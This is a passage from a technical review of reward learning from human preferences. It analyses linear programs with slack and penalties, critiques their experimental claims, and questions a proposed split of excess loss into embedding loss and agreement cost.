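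The penalty also measures the size of the shortfalls, not the number of reversed pairs. An integer version of the program adds λ for each pair whose linear gap is below η. If λ is large enough, this version minimizes the number of such pairs. But integer programs are hard to solve, so Nasipuri and colleagues penalize the shortfalls instead.

The two versions can give different rankings. In Example 1, θ = (η, 0) minimises both the slack and the total shortfall, so the non-integer version leaves b and d tied whatever the value of λ. The integer version switches to θ = (2η, η) once λ exceeds 2η. This doubles the slack to 4η but gives a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c, the ranking that linear Kemeny and LCPO return.

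Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the penalty with one voter and four candidates, c₁ to c₄, whose single feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The ballot is c₃ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₄ ≻ c₁. With η = 1, the minimum-slack program gives θ ≈ −0.016, which reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive θ reverses only two. They report that the penalised program with λ = 30 gives θ ≈ 0.016. But that value has a larger total shortfall than θ ≈ −0.016 (6.9 against 5.1) and more slack (4.95 against 3.03), so it can't be the optimum of the program as they state it. The negative θ is best for every λ, because the gaps to c₄ dominate the shortfalls.

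### Experiments

For the synthetic data, Nasipuri and colleagues drew 50 candidates with 25 random features and ranked them with a random θ. Each of 11 voters then submitted a scrambled version of this ranking, drawn from a Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the more pairs they reverse. The scrambling ranged from none to completely random, with 20 repetitions at each level. They compared the θ from each of their programs with a linear Bradley-Terry fit, without slack. The penalised program reversed the fewest pairs and Bradley-Terry the most, and the difference widened as voters disagreed more. With six candidates and five features, where a linear model can produce every ranking, neither program reversed any pair.

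The main experiment used the 500 groups from the deliberation data described earlier. The table shows the share of all pairs in P that each θ reversed. Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the 768-feature embedding to get the smaller numbers of features.

| Features | Minimum slack | Penalised | Bradley-Terry | Slack used, as share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.5% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 63% |
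| 250 | 21.7% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 56% |
| 500 | 14.6% | 13.3% | 20.5% | 39% |
| 768 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 17.5% | 10% |

The last column is for the minimum-slack program. With θ = 0, each group's four statements need a total slack of at most 4η, so with η = 0.00001 the 500 groups together need at most 0.02.

Nasipuri and colleagues report a "16.12%" reduction in violations with 768 features. The figure is in percentage points: violations fall from 17.51% to 1.39%, a relative reduction of 92%. The minimum-slack program achieves nearly all of this, and the penalty for θ's mistakes contributes only 0.2 points. About 40 of at most 3,000 pairs remain reversed. With 150 features, the advantage over Bradley-Terry shrinks to 2.2 points, and Bradley-Terry reverses fewer of the unanimous pairs.

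All these figures are in-sample, because Nasipuri and colleagues count reversals on the same pairs they used to fit θ, and they describe no held-out test. This matters most with 768 features. If we extend Cover's coin calculation to rankings within separate groups, with features in general position, a linear model needs about 960 features to have an even chance of reproducing random rankings in all 500 groups of four. A model with 768 features could therefore fit much of this data even if the votes had nothing to do with the features. Since θ is meant to score new responses, its error on unseen groups would be more useful.

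The choice of baseline also favours the new programs. The experiment measures how many majority verdicts each method contradicts, and the new programs fit those verdicts directly, whereas the Bradley-Terry baseline uses the individual votes. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the majority verdicts would have been a closer comparison.

### Adding shared features instead

Slack gives each candidate a private feature, which is useless for new candidates. A richer embedding adds features that all candidates share. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that this has a cost. They let the reward be any function of the embedding and measure its excess loss, meaning its cross-entropy loss minus the loss of a perfect prediction of how often people prefer each response. They prove that

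excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from giving different responses the same features, which forces them to have the same reward. The agreement cost arises when no set of rewards fits all the preferences that remain visible, for instance because they form a cycle.

In their example, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. The responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges y₁ and y₃. Their preferences against y₂ then average to 1/2, which removes the cycle, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. With both features, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle remains and no rewards can fit it.

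Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the excess loss, provided the reward gaps aren't too extreme:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P̄

Here e is the average squared error from merging responses, and P̄ is the weighted frequency of visible cycles in which each response beats the next with probability at least ½ + δ. The factor ℓ is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). As the embedding becomes richer, e falls and a lower bound on P̄ rises. Dong and colleagues conclude that an embedding of intermediate size may be best.

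That conclusion doesn't follow for the best reward on each embedding. In the three-response example, the lowest excess loss is about 0.038 with either embedding, and adding the second feature only moves that loss from one term to the other. More generally, if a richer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, every reward available before is still available, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise.

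Dong and colleagues tested the split on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The total could not have risen if the embeddings had been nested and the fits exact, so the increase must come from how they obtained the rewards or the embeddings. For example, in one of their two methods they averaged the rewards implied by a fixed language model instead of fitting new ones.

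In repeated training, each round fits a reward and then shifts the responses towards those with high rewards. Neither term of the excess loss is guaranteed to fall from round to round, and the process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose.

Linear rewards have a further limitation that this split doesn't isolate. In Example 1, all four candidates have different features and the majorities form no cycle, so some function of the features could produce the majority ranking, but no linear one can. A suitable third feature would fix this. For instance, a feature that is 1 for d and 0 for the others, with a negative weight, would put d last. If the feature described a real property of d, a near-copy of d would share it and rank low too.
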